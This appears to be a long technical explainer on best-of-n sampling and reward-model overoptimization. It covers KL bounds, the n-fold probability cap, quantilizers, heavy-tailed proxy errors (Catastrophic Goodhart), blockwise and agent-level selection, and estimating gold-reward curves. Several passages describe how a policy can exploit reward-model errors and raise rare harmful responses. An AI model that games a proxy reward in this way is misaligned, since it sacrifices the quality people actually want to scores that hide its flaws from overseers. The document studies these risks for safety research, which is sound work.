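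The formula never underestimates the KL divergence, so it is a safe limit on how far best-of-n can drift from the reference policy. The limit holds for every prompt, so it also holds for the average over any set of prompts. Earlier experiments, including that of Gao and colleagues, plot reward or win rate against the formula's value. Beirami and colleagues conclude that best-of-n achieves its gains with no more KL divergence than these plots show. In the extreme case of the coin, best-of-64 wins three quarters of the time against a single flip, counting ties as half. The formula gives a KL divergence of 3.17 nats, but the true value is 0.69.

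The same error can mislead anyone who uses best-of-n to test a reward model. Suppose gold reward starts to fall at n = 150, which the formula puts at 4.0 nats, and a developer concludes that reinforcement learning against this reward model is safe up to about 4 nats. If the test prompts mostly had short answers, the fall may have started at 1 nat. Or suppose gold reward is still rising at n = 1,000, and the developer reports that the reward model withstood 5.9 nats of optimization. If three quarters of the prompts had a top-scoring answer of probability one half, the average across prompts was only about 2.0 nats. Gold reward on a prompt may also level off because best-of-n already returns the same answer every time, in which case more samples reveal nothing further about the reward model on that prompt.

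In the five-response example, best-of-100 has only a 1% chance of drawing the top-scoring response. If the reward model scored that response highest by mistake, a best-of-100 test would almost always miss the error, even though the formula gives 3.6 nats of selection. If reinforcement learning found the response, it could train the model to produce it every time, which corresponds to 9.2 nats.

Much of the early work used summaries and web-researched answers, which run to many tokens, so the error in those experiments is probably tiny. For other prompts, showing that selection reached at least a certain number of nats requires a lower bound on the divergence, which neither the formula nor the estimates above provide. The gap theorem shows that the divergence is at least the formula's value minus four times the expected number of pairs in a pool with the same score. This bound is useful when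 samples rarely tie, but where ties are common it falls below zero and is uninformative. Phan and colleagues give a lower bound for soft best-of-n that works even then. They average a selected response's chance of selection against many fresh pools and multiply by n to estimate the density ratio, then average the logarithm of this estimate over many selected responses. The result is on average no higher than the true divergence, and it approaches the true value as the number of fresh pools grows.

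## What a fixed n guarantees, and how selections add up

Two policies with the same KL divergence from the base policy can carry very different risks. KL divergence is an average, so a policy can make a few responses enormously more probable and still have a small divergence. Best-of-n also limits each response individually, making none more than n times as probable as it was under the base policy.

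### No response becomes more than n times as likely

The proof takes one line of algebra. The exact probability that best-of-n returns y is a difference of two n-th powers, which factors as

π_n(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ = (F(y) − F⁻(y)) · (F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ + F(y)ⁿ⁻²·F⁻(y) + … + F⁻(y)ⁿ⁻¹)

The first factor is π_ref(y). The second is a sum of n terms, none larger than 1, so π_n(y) ≤ n·π_ref(y).

If a set of responses has reference probability p, any rule that picks one of n samples picks a response from that set with probability at most 1 − (1−p)ⁿ, which is never larger than n·p. This holds even when scores tie.

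The cap on single responses also limits expected harm. Let c(y) be the cost of response y, where the cost is never negative and nobody needs to know it in advance. Then

average cost under best-of-n = Σ π_n(y)·c(y) ≤ n · Σ π_ref(y)·c(y)

so the average cost grows at most n-fold, whatever the reward model does. The condition that costs are never negative matters. If half of the responses cost 1 and the other half cost −1 (a benefit), the reference policy's average cost is zero, and n times zero is still zero. But a reward model that prefers the costly half raises the average to 0.5 with only two samples.

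### The same nats without the cap

Suppose a harmful response, or a group of them, has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the reference policy. Best-of-64 raises this to at most 0.64%, even if the reward model scores those responses above all others. Over a million prompts, that is at most about 6,400 harmful responses, compared with 100 from the reference policy.

An arbitrary policy with the same 3.17 nats as best-of-64 can do much worse. The cheapest way to raise an event from probability p to probability a is to scale up every response in the event by the same factor and scale down all the others by a common factor. This has a KL divergence of

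a · log(a/p) + (1−a) · log((1−a)/(1−p))

With p = 0.0001 and a = 0.418, this is 3.49 − 0.32 = 3.17 nats. The policy gives a harmful response on about 42% of prompts, and each of those responses has become about 4,200 times as likely. This increase adds few nats to the average because the logarithm of 4,200 is only 8.3. The table gives the same comparison for other values of n.

| n | log n − (n−1)/n, in nats | Most that best-of-n can make of a 1-in-10,000 event | Most that any policy with those nats can make of it |
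|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.04% | 11% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.16% | 26% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.64% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 9.5% | 71% |

The gap widens for rarer events. For an event with a one-in-a-million probability, best-of-64 can raise the probability to at most 0.0064%, a hundredth of the previous limit, while an arbitrary policy with a KL divergence of 3.17 nats can still raise it to 27%. A KL limit therefore gives little protection against very rare disasters.

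Sriraman and Block use a measure of distance that does reflect such increases. Their *coverage* at a threshold M is the probability that a policy gives a response whose density ratio is at least M. For the policy that reaches 42%, coverage at M = 4,000 is 42%. For best-of-64, coverage is zero at any threshold above 64, although about half of the winners have a density ratio of 32 or more.

The n-fold limit describes the worst case. If the reward model's scores are unrelated to the harm, best-of-n leaves the probability of a harmful response at 1 in 10,000, and if the harmful responses all score in the lower half, best-of-64 almost never selects one.

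### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the same argument in *Quantilizers* (2016), a paper on how to limit an agent whose goals are incomplete. An agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility may do great damage if its utility function leaves something out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

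A *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. Each action in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely and every other action becomes impossible, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. This limit is ten times for the top 10% and a hundred times for the top 1%.

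Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same guarantee does better. If no action's probability may be multiplied by more than 1/q, the best strategy raises the highest-ranked actions to that limit until the probabilities add up to 1, which happens exactly when those actions make up the top fraction q of the original distribution.

Best-of-n has the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 1/n, but its soft cutoff makes it less selective. With a cap of 64, the quantilizer's choice is on average 0.8% from the top of the ranking, while the best-of-64 winner is on average 1.5% from the top.

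*Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests building a quantilizer by sampling from a generative model under a suitable condition, such as a minimum score. Someone who doesn't know the right minimum can approximate the quantilizer by drawing 640 responses and returning one of the ten best at random. Each sample has at most a one-in-ten chance of selection, so no response becomes more than 640/10 = 64 times as likely. Drawing more samples and enlarging the top group in proportion improves the approximation without raising this cap. Sriraman and Block also separate the strength of selection from the number of samples. They add to best-of-n a penalty based on a quantity related to coverage, and prove that this variant's performance does not decay as the number of samples grows.

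The strength of the guarantee depends on the base distribution. *Explained simply quantilizers* describes the chance of a quantilizer doing something extreme as minuscule, but this holds only if the base distribution's chance of doing so is far smaller than q. If a language model gives harmful answers to 2% of some kind of prompt, best-of-64 can raise this to 73%. The n-fold limit is then 128%, which rules nothing out because it is above 100%.

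Rare, extreme costs cause a different problem, because testing can easily miss them. If a response with a probability of one in a million does a million units of damage, it adds 1 to the reference policy's average cost, but 10,000 test samples will miss it 99% of the time. The n-fold bound still holds, but nobody has measured the average cost it multiplies. *When to use quantilization* makes a similar point about AI in general, whose actions can bring astronomical harms or benefits. It concludes that quantilizing beats plain imitation only where some actions are fairly common in the base distribution and much better than imitation.

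MIRI gives another reason to cap probabilities. An agent that accepts any good enough result might build a maximizer to get it, since maximizing is a very effective way to reach a threshold. A quantilizer can avoid this if its base distribution rarely includes handing decisions to a maximizer, because the cap keeps an action rare only if it was already rare in the base distribution.

### When the reward model's errors have heavy tails

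*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studied the case where the proxy reward is the gold reward plus an error. It found that how badly a limit on KL divergence alone can fail depends on how often the error is extreme. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Normal distributions are light-tailed, while power laws, which describe quantities such as the sizes of large financial losses, are heavy-tailed.

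They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, with a finite average, then some policy has an average proxy reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The construction picks a high threshold t and scales up all responses that score above t until their total probability is c/t. Since each of them scores more than t, together they add at least about c to the average. The KL divergence is about

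(c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(score > t) )

With heavy tails, −log P(score > t) grows more slowly than t, so the whole expression shrinks to zero as t increases.

Suppose, for example, that a score exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1, so its average is 1.5, and that c is 10. With a threshold of 10,000, the policy raises the probability of exceeding the threshold from 10⁻¹² to one in a thousand. The average score rises by 15, and the KL divergence is 0.02 nats. With a threshold of a million, the average still rises by 15, but the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. This policy differs from the reference policy on about one response in 100,000, so reading its ordinary output would hardly ever reveal the difference.

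To apply the result to language models, Kwa and colleagues assume that generation only appends tokens and that the reward depends only on the finished text. Both assumptions are reasonable for a model that writes answers. They also assume that the gold reward is light-tailed, so a small KL divergence keeps its average close to the reference level. In the example, nearly all of the 15-point gain would therefore be error. The argument does not require the error to be independent of quality.

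Best-of-n with a fixed n cannot produce this construction. The policy with the threshold of one million makes its top responses 10¹³ times as likely, and best-of-n would need at least 10¹³ samples to do the same. Because the scores in the example are never negative, the average proxy reward under best-of-n is at most n times 1.5. Raising the average by 15 through best-of-n takes about 1,800 samples and 6.5 nats of KL divergence.

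Kwa and colleagues are cautious about how often training would produce such a policy, because other kinds of policy also score well and the training dynamics determine which one results. They think it more likely that proxy reward and KL divergence would both grow, which may allow the gold reward to grow too. In practice, reinforcement learning can learn to favour extreme responses only if some turn up during training, and a score high enough to matter despite being so rare would stand out in the logs. This helps only if someone checks the logs and the policy cannot find such responses without having tried them.

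### Heavy tails as n grows

Letting n grow removes the protection. Kwa and colleagues also consider selection by threshold, which keeps only responses whose proxy reward is at least t, as a quantilizer does. They assume that the error and the gold reward are independent. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense) and the gold reward has sufficiently lighter tails, the average gold reward of the selected responses returns to the reference level as t increases. If the error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential, and the gold reward has no upper limit, this average grows without limit.

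Both results also hold for best-of-n when scores do not tie. Given the second-highest score in the pool, the winner is a random draw from the reference policy's responses above that score. So best-of-n selects by a threshold that varies from pool to pool and rises towards the highest possible score as n grows.

In a small example, the average gold reward rises under mild selection and returns to its reference level as selection gets stricter. Suppose the gold reward is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the error independently exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Without selection, the average gold reward is 0. Among the top 52% of responses by proxy reward it is 0.93, because a response with a gold reward of −1 needs an error above 3 to get a proxy reward above 2. The average falls to 0.78 among the top 7%, 0.29 among the top 0.1%, and 0.03 among the top millionth, where nearly every response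 scored high because of a huge error. If the error were exponentially distributed with an average of 1, the selected responses would keep an average gold reward of 0.76 however strict the threshold.

Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward function prevents the failure under a KL penalty, though clipping rewards can distort the objective (a trading agent with clipped rewards would ignore huge losses). This remedy does not help best-of-n, which makes the same choices when all scores are squeezed into a bounded range without changing their order.

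The assumption that the error is independent of the gold reward is the weakest part of the argument, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that practice seems to violate it. In their counterexample, the gold reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for responses whose gold reward is within 1 of the average and is zero for all others. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, but strict selection mostly picks mediocre responses with noisy scores, so the average gold reward of the selected responses levels off. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0. The limit is actually 1, because the best of the noisy responses clear a high threshold most easily, but that is still a limit, whereas with independent errors the gold reward would have grown indefinitely.

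They also checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. They had Llama 7B-chat generate 16,000 short texts and scored them with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The scores looked approximately normal. For 30,000 sequences of random tokens, it was unclear whether the scores had heavy tails. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that gave the best one on 1% of prompts would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

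These tests are reassuring, but they covered only two older, fairly small models and a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Light-tailed scores also suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. Kwa and colleagues expect heavy tails to be more of a risk with future sources of reward, since heavy-tailed quantities are common in the real world. They also note that light tails do not explain the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured, which they suspect comes from dependence between error and quality.

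### Selecting at every step

A system can also select more than once per prompt, choosing the best of several sentences, then the best of several next sentences, and so on. The density ratios of the steps multiply, so their logarithms add. By the *chain rule* for KL divergence, the divergence of the whole sequence is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the sequences that the new policy produces.

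Ten successive best-of-4 choices and one best-of-40 choice both take 40 samples. The ten small choices can add up to 10 × 0.64 = 6.4 nats, while the single choice has at most 2.7. The cap on how much selection can multiply a sequence's probability differs much more. It is 40 for the single choice and 4¹⁰, or about a million, for the ten small ones. A single choice would need an n of about 1,600 to reach 6.4 nats, and its cap would be 1,600, so the number of nats doesn't determine the cap when selection happens in several steps.

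Steps that look harmless on their own can therefore add up to something the reference policy almost never does. Suppose a bad outcome requires ten particular steps in a row, each with a probability of 1/4. The reference policy completes the sequence about once in a million attempts. If the reward model scores the required step highest each time, best-of-4 sampling at every step takes it with probability 1 − 0.75⁴ = 0.68 and completes all ten on 2.2% of attempts. A single best-of-40 selection among finished sequences could raise the probability of the bad outcome to at most 0.004%.

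*Blockwise best-of-n*, which Mudgal and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies this kind of selection to text. The program samples n continuations of B tokens each, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats from there until the response ends. The reward model has to score unfinished responses, ideally by predicting the reward of the finished one. Beirami and colleagues prove that

KL ≤ (average number of blocks per response) · ( log n − (n−1)/n )

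where the average runs over the responses that the blockwise method produces, and a partly filled last block counts as a whole one. The proof splits the log density ratio into a part for the first block and a part for everything after it. The first block is an ordinary best-of-n choice, so its part averages at most log n − (n−1)/n. The same argument then applies to the next block, and so on to the end. For a 200-token response in blocks of 20 with n = 4, the bound is the same 6.4 nats as for the ten choices above.

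This is only an upper bound, like the formula for a single choice, and it gets looser as blocks get shorter, because short continuations often repeat. With one-token blocks and n = 64, the bound is 3.17 nats per token, or 635 nats for 200 tokens. But at a step where the highest-scoring token already has probability 0.6, the true divergence is at most 0.51 nats.

Blockwise selection that keeps one of four continuations ten times in a row in effect searches an exponentially large number of complete responses, though the program generates only 40 short pieces. This makes it both efficient and riskier. Beirami and colleagues report that the method generally reaches a similar trade-off between reward and KL divergence with an n about ten times smaller. A developer who sees "n = 4" in the settings could easily mistake this for mild selection.

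### Agents that take many actions

An agent that issues commands or calls tools also makes a sequence of choices. If it takes 50 actions and selects each as the best of four, the total can reach 32 nats, as much as picking the best of about 180 trillion complete runs. The environment's own randomness, such as what a web page contains, doesn't add to this total. Given the same actions, the environment behaves the same way with or without selection, so its probabilities cancel in the density ratio.

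The n-fold limit on cost still holds if the reference policy's expected cost at each step is at most c, whatever happened before. Best-of-n then keeps the expected cost at each step to at most n·c, so the limit on the total also grows only n-fold. The ten-step example fails this condition because its tenth step is harmless after most histories and disastrous after one. MIRI reports that Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to decisions over many steps, assuming that costs are independent. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the best policy, so the computation is "not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimization".

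Letting the agent finish n complete runs and keeping the best restores the cap of n, but only if the discarded runs have no effects. If 64 copies of an agent each send real emails, deleting 63 of the transcripts doesn't undo the emails those copies sent. If each copy independently has probability p of doing something rare and harmful, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1−p)⁶⁴, whichever run the program keeps. Selection among complete runs therefore needs a simulation or a sandbox that a program can reset.

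### Selecting from a model that is already optimized

Developers often apply best-of-n to a model that has already gone through reinforcement learning or some other optimization. The formula then gives the distance from that model, which leaves out the distance the model had already moved. Write π₀ for the original reference policy, π₁ for the optimized model and π₂ for best-of-n applied to π₁. Then

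KL(π₂ ‖ π₀) = KL(π₂ ‖ π₁) + average of log( π₁(y) / π₀(y) ) over responses y from π₂

The last term can be larger than the KL divergence of π₁ from π₀ because it averages over the responses that best-of-n selects. If a developer trains a model to reproduce best-of-4 exactly, then draws four responses from the new model and keeps the best according to the same reward model, the result is the best of 16 draws from the original. Its KL divergence from the original is 1.84 nats, while adding up two rounds of best-of-4 gives only 1.27. The second round favours the same responses as the first, so the first round's increase in log-probability is larger on average among the second round's winners. Five such rounds amount to best-of-1,024, with a KL divergence of 5.9 nats, compared with 3.2 from adding up the rounds.

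If the second round used a score unrelated to the first, the total would be exactly 1.27 nats, and if it preferred what the first had rejected, the total would be lower. With a model trained by reinforcement learning, we cannot tell in advance which case applies, but we can easily estimate the last term by running a sample of the winners through both models and averaging the difference between the two log-probabilities of each response.

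Density ratios also multiply when best-of-n is applied after training. If training has made a harmful response 1,000 times as likely, best-of-64 can make it up to 64,000 times as likely as it was originally. Someone who tests the reward model on the original policy's responses and then reports only "best-of-64, 3.17 nats" has left out most of the movement away from the tested responses. Retraining the reward model on new comparisons from the optimized model makes the optimized model a reasonable new starting point when considering the reward model's errors, but not when considering harms that the developers checked only in the original model.

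## Why best-of-n makes a clean yardstick, and how one pool of samples gives the whole curve

To study how a reward model fails under optimization, an experimenter needs to set the strength of the optimization and measure the gold reward at each strength. Best-of-n allows both with little compute. OpenAI recommends it for empirical studies of Goodhart's law because it performs reliably and its mathematics is simple.

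### What makes it clean

Best-of-n involves no training, so it has no learning rate or other training settings to choose. When gold reward falls during reinforcement learning, the cause may be the reward model or a badly chosen learning rate. Gao and colleagues mostly used default settings for their reinforcement learning algorithm and warn that other settings might produce different trends.

The settings of the reference policy still matter because they determine where the curve starts. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) tuned their plain model's sampling temperature and amount of supervised training. This closed much of the gap they had first seen between that model and the one trained by reinforcement learning. If the reference model is poorly tuned, a best-of-n curve may likewise show gains that better tuning would have given without any selection.

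The log n formula gives the horizontal position of every point before sampling starts. The positions are the same for every reward model, so curves for different reward models can be compared point by point. On prompts with short answers, the formula gives only an upper bound, and the estimator from Beirami and colleagues is more accurate.

The scale of the rewards doesn't matter in best-of-n, but it does in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. In that case, doubling every score has the same effect on the objective as halving the penalty, so the same settings produce different amounts of optimization for reward models with different scales.

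Every response that best-of-n returns is a sample from the reference policy. This helps people reading the responses, and it also helps the gold judge, which in these experiments is usually a model that can fail on strange text. Nakano and colleagues found that their automatic judge predicted human preference well as long as no one had used reinforcement learning against the reward model.

Finally, a single integer, n, sets the amount of optimization. Any two laboratories with the same reference policy and reward model get the same policy from best-of-64, whereas reinforcement learning runs that stop at the same KL divergence can still produce different policies.

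### Every group of n in one pool

The obvious way to measure a best-of-n curve is to run best-of-n many times for each n and average the gold rewards of the selected answers. Nakano and colleagues call this very wasteful, because each run takes n new answers that are not reused for other values of n. Even one run for each n from 1 to 64 would take 2,080 answers per question.

They instead use the subset-average estimator, drawing one pool of N answers per question, with N at least as large as the largest n of interest. For each n, they consider every possible group of n answers from the pool, select the answer with the highest proxy reward in each group, and average the gold rewards of the selected answers.

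Nobody has to list the groups. Sort the pool by proxy reward, so that rank 1 is the lowest and rank N the highest. The sample of rank k wins a group if it belongs to the group and the other n−1 members all come from the k−1 samples below it. There are C(k−1, n−1) such groups, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and C(N, n) groups in all. The estimate is therefore

estimated gold reward of best-of-n = Σ [ C(k−1, n−1) / C(N, n) ] · gold(k)

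where k runs from n to N and gold(k) is the gold reward of the sample of rank k. Samples ranked below n get no weight, because they cannot win a group of n. The weights add up to 1 because every group has exactly one winner.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many pools. Each group is n independent draws from the reference policy, so the expected gold reward of its winner is exactly that of best-of-n. The groups overlap heavily, but this doesn't bias the estimate, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations even when the terms are dependent.

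### Four samples, worked through

Suppose a pool has four samples whose gold rewards, in rising order of proxy reward, are 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2. The sample with the highest proxy reward has the second-lowest gold reward. The table gives each sample's weight for each n.

| Sample | Gold reward | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 (lowest proxy) | 0.1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
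| Rank 2 | 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Rank 3 | 0.9 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Rank 4 (highest proxy) | 0.2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| **Estimate** | | 0.425 | 0.483 | 0.375 | 0.200 |

For n = 2, the sum is 0.5/6 + 0.9/3 + 0.2/2 = 0.483. The curve estimated from this one pool of four samples rises and then falls.

The case n = 2 also shows where the gain in precision comes from. Running best-of-2 twice on the same four samples requires splitting them into two pairs, which can be done in three ways. Two of the splits give an average gold reward of 0.55 and the third gives 0.35. Which split one gets depends on the order in which the samples arrived, and that order carries no information. The subset-average estimator takes the mean of all three, 0.483, so its variance can never be larger than that of the estimate from a single split.

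Drawing n responses from the pool with replacement makes the selection weaker than it should be, because the same response can come up more than once. For n = 4 in the example, it would give 0.39 on average, compared with 0.2 from the subset-average estimator.

### Computing the weights, and reusing the pool

For large pools the binomial coefficients overflow ordinary arithmetic (C(8192, 4096) has more than 2,400 digits), but the weights can be computed without them. The top sample's weight is n/N, and the weight of rank k−1 is the weight of rank k multiplied by (k−n)/(k−1). In the example with n = 2, this gives weights of 1/2, 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

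The estimator in effect reweights ordinary samples. The top sample would have weight 1/N in a plain average, and best-of-n multiplies that weight by n, which is also the most it can multiply the probability of any response. In a large pool, the other weights likewise approach 1/N times the density ratio n·u^(n−1), where u is the sample's percentile rank.

Each response's gold reward is fixed, so it needs computing only once. To test a second reward model, the experimenter scores the same pool with it, sorts again and applies the same weights. Any other property of a response can replace the gold reward in the calculation. Gao and colleagues used the proxy reward to get the proxy curve, and using the number of tokens shows whether selection is lengthening the answers.

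### The WebGPT curve

Nakano and colleagues developed the estimator because human evaluations were noisy and expensive. With 100 comparisons, a preference rate near 68% has a standard error of almost five percentage points, which could hide the difference between two nearby values of n. They therefore trained a second, "validation" reward model with 175 billion parameters on a separate split of the comparison data. The original reward model chose the best samples, and the validation model scored them.

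For the 175-billion-parameter WebGPT model, the predicted curve matched human preference well up to n = 64. People preferred the best-of-64 answer to the plain model's answer 68% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.75 on the Bradley–Terry scale.

The whole curve also helps in choosing n. Nakano and colleagues compared curves for models of several sizes to see whether a given amount of computation was better used on a larger model or on more samples. Some selection was generally an efficient use of computation, but too much was not. The efficient combinations included best-of-4 for the 760-million-parameter model, best-of-16 for the 13-billion-parameter model and best-of-64 for the 175-billion-parameter model.

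### Pool size and the largest n

The pool size N must be at least the largest n, and the estimate gets noisy well before n reaches N. At n = N there is only one group, and the estimate is the gold reward of a single response. For smaller n, the effective number of responses is the number of equally weighted responses that would average out the noise in the gold rewards equally well. It equals 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, or about 2N/n − 1 when n is large. Splitting the pool into separate groups of n would give only N/n winners. The table uses a pool of 8,192 samples.

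| n | Weight of the top sample | Effective number of responses | Winners from separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.8% | 255 | 128 |
| 1,000 | 12% | 15 | 8 |
| 4,096 | 50% | 3 | 2 |
| 8,192 | 100% | 1 | 1 |

The estimator almost doubles the effective sample size for moderate n but doesn't increase it at the largest n, where optimization is strongest and overoptimization is most likely to appear.

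Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, chose a pool of this size. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, at temperature 1. They estimated gold reward at logarithmically spaced values of n, up to the full pool. The curve therefore extends to 8.0 nats, but its last point is estimated from 128 responses, one per prompt. They used the same pools, just over a million responses in all, to test 50 proxy reward models, ten for each of five combinations of model size and label noise.

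### How many prompts

The curve for a single prompt is jagged however large the pool is, because at large n it jumps each time a new winner appears. Gao and colleagues print the winners for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000 the winner was an answer about a tornado, with a gold reward of −0.34. An answer about a bore hole then won with 0.27, and at n = 30,000 an answer about a pothole won with 0.55. The winner's proxy reward never fell as n grew. The gold model also wrongly scored the pothole answer above "A sponge", the correct answer. Averaging over prompts doesn't remove errors that the gold model makes consistently.

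Each prompt needs a pool of at least as many responses as the largest n on the curve. Beyond that, extra responses usually reduce the standard error more on new prompts than in deeper pools. Suppose that the gold reward of a response varies with a standard deviation of 1 around what its proxy rank predicts, and that the gain from selection varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 128 prompts and 8,192 responses each, the standard error at n = 64 is 0.045, nearly all of it from the differences between prompts. Spreading the same million responses over 1,024 prompts, with 1,024 each, cuts it to 0.017, but the curve then stops at n = 1,024, or 5.9 nats.

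The curve also depends on the choice of prompts. Of the 128 prompts that Aouad and colleagues used, about a third concerned coding and only eight creative writing, so we can learn little about creative writing from the average. They kept these prompts out of the reward models' training data. This matters because a reward model may be more accurate on prompts it has trained on, and overoptimization would then appear later than it does in use.

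### Averaging over prompts, and reading the result

The sorting has to happen within each prompt, because best-of-n only chooses among answers to the same question, and a reward model may score all the answers to an easy question above all the answers to a hard one. The experimenter therefore computes the estimate for each prompt and averages the estimates with equal weight.

Aouad and colleagues also subtract each prompt's average gold reward at n = 1, taken over its full pool, so the curve starts at zero and shows the gain over ordinary sampling. Otherwise, differences in difficulty between prompts would add noise to every point. They then divide the gains by one fixed standard deviation of the gold reward to compare curves for different proxies on the same scale.

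Points for nearby values of n are estimated from almost the same responses, so their errors are correlated. This makes comparisons between neighbouring points more accurate than the points themselves, but it also makes the curve look smooth even when it is wrong. Error bars should therefore come from the variation between prompts, for example by recomputing the curve on many random resamples of the prompts.

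For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues take the highest point of the estimated curve as the best achievable gold reward. This value is too high on average because taking the maximum of noisy estimates favors those with upward errors, just as best-of-n favors samples that the reward model overrates. The bias is probably small where the curve is estimated precisely and larger near n = N. An experimenter can remove it by choosing n on half of the prompts and measuring the gold reward at that n on the other half.

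### A gold judge separate from the proxy

If the same model both selects and grades, the curve can only rise in expectation, whether or not real quality improves. A separate judge fixes this only to the extent that its errors differ from the proxy's. Nakano and colleagues expect their validation model to overestimate human preference once n is large enough. Both of their reward models were trained on the same kind of comparisons, so they are likely to share some mistakes, and a response that exploits a shared mistake scores well on both. Gao and colleagues list substantial correlation between reward models as one reason their synthetic results might not carry over to real settings.

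Aouad and colleagues use a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies of at most 4 billion from a different model family. Because the gold model also supplies the proxies' training labels, it is the truth by definition, and the experiment cleanly measures how far selection drifts from it. Only human judgments, as in the WebGPT check, can show how far selection drifts from what people want.

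### What the yardstick assumes

The formula and the estimator both assume independent samples. Samples that resemble each other give less selection than the same number of independent ones. During reinforcement learning, Nakano and colleagues saved effort by having the model write 15 more answers from the references it had already collected. That is sensible in training, but a pool made this way would contain groups of 16 answers based on the same sources, and best-of-16 within such a group could not choose between sources.

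Samples chosen to differ from one another cause the opposite error, making the formula understate the KL divergence. Suppose a sampler always drew exactly one of its n samples from each successive 1/n of the ranking. The winner would always come from the top 1/n, and the KL divergence would be log n, which for large n is almost a nat more than the formula gives. Methods that ask a model for several different answers at once, or that discard near-duplicates, tend to cause this kind of error.

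The reference policy also has to stay fixed. If a developer updates the model or edits the system prompt halfway through sampling, the pool mixes two policies, and its curve describes neither. If two curves use different reference policies, 3 nats on each is a distance from a different model.

The last assumption is that selection happens only once per response. Selecting at every block of text, or at every action of an agent, applies more optimization than the n in the settings suggests. So does a user who asks a best-of-16 system for four answers and keeps their favourite, because they select a second time, using their own criterion instead of the reward model's score. Systems that keep sampling until a score passes a threshold have no fixed n, so neither the formula nor the subset weights apply.

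## How gold reward rises and falls as n grows

In best-of-n sampling, gold reward tends to rise quickly over the first few samples, then more slowly, and with an imperfect reward model it eventually falls. The rise would slow even if the proxy and gold rewards were identical.

### Why gains grow like a square root

Suppose the rewards of the reference policy's responses to a given prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The probability that a response beats the average by more than z standard deviations falls roughly like exp(−z²/2). The best of n responses usually scores near the level that one response in n exceeds. Setting exp(−z²/2) equal to 1/n gives z = √(2 log n), so the best of n beats the average by about σ√(2 log n). Doubling this gain requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from 16 to 65,536.

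The approximation σ√(2 log n) is accurate only for very large n. At n = 64 it gives 2.88 standard deviations, while the true average is 2.34. Replacing log n with the KL divergence K = log n − (n−1)/n gives a closer value of 2.52. This value can't fall below the true average, because σ√(2K) is an upper bound on the gain of every policy that is K nats from the reference policy. Aouad and colleagues give a short proof of the bound and trace the idea to a 2016 analysis of the bias that arises when people choose what to report after looking at the data.

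The proof starts with any function f of the response. Let Z be the average of exp(f) under the reference policy, and let π_f be the policy that gives response y the probability π_ref(y)·exp(f(y))/Z. Writing out the logarithms shows that, for any policy π,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = KL(π ‖ π_f) + (average of f under π) − log Z

A KL divergence is never negative, so dropping KL(π ‖ π_f) gives

average of f under π ≤ K + log Z

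Now choose f(y) = t·(r(y) − μ), where r is the reward, μ is its average under the reference policy and t is any positive number. For a normal distribution, Z = exp(t²σ²/2). Dividing by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where both terms equal σ√(K/2), and their sum is σ√(2K).

The proof does not depend on which reward r is, so if gold rewards follow a normal distribution, the ceiling also applies to the gain in gold reward, however good the reward model is.

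The shape of the curve depends on the distribution of rewards. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of n averages n/(n+1), and the gain soon levels off. If they follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, the best of n averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is close to log n + 0.58, so the gain grows in proportion to the nats rather than to their square root. With the heavy-tailed rewards that Kwa and colleagues studied, Z is infinite and there is no ceiling.

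Researchers therefore often plot gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence. With normal rewards and a perfect reward model, the curve is close to a straight line, so a bend suggests that one of these assumptions fails. Gao and colleagues choose d because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. Moving a coin's probability of heads from 50% to 60% gives a KL divergence of 0.020 nats, and moving it twice as far, to 70%, gives 0.082, about four times as much.

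### The law that Gao and colleagues found

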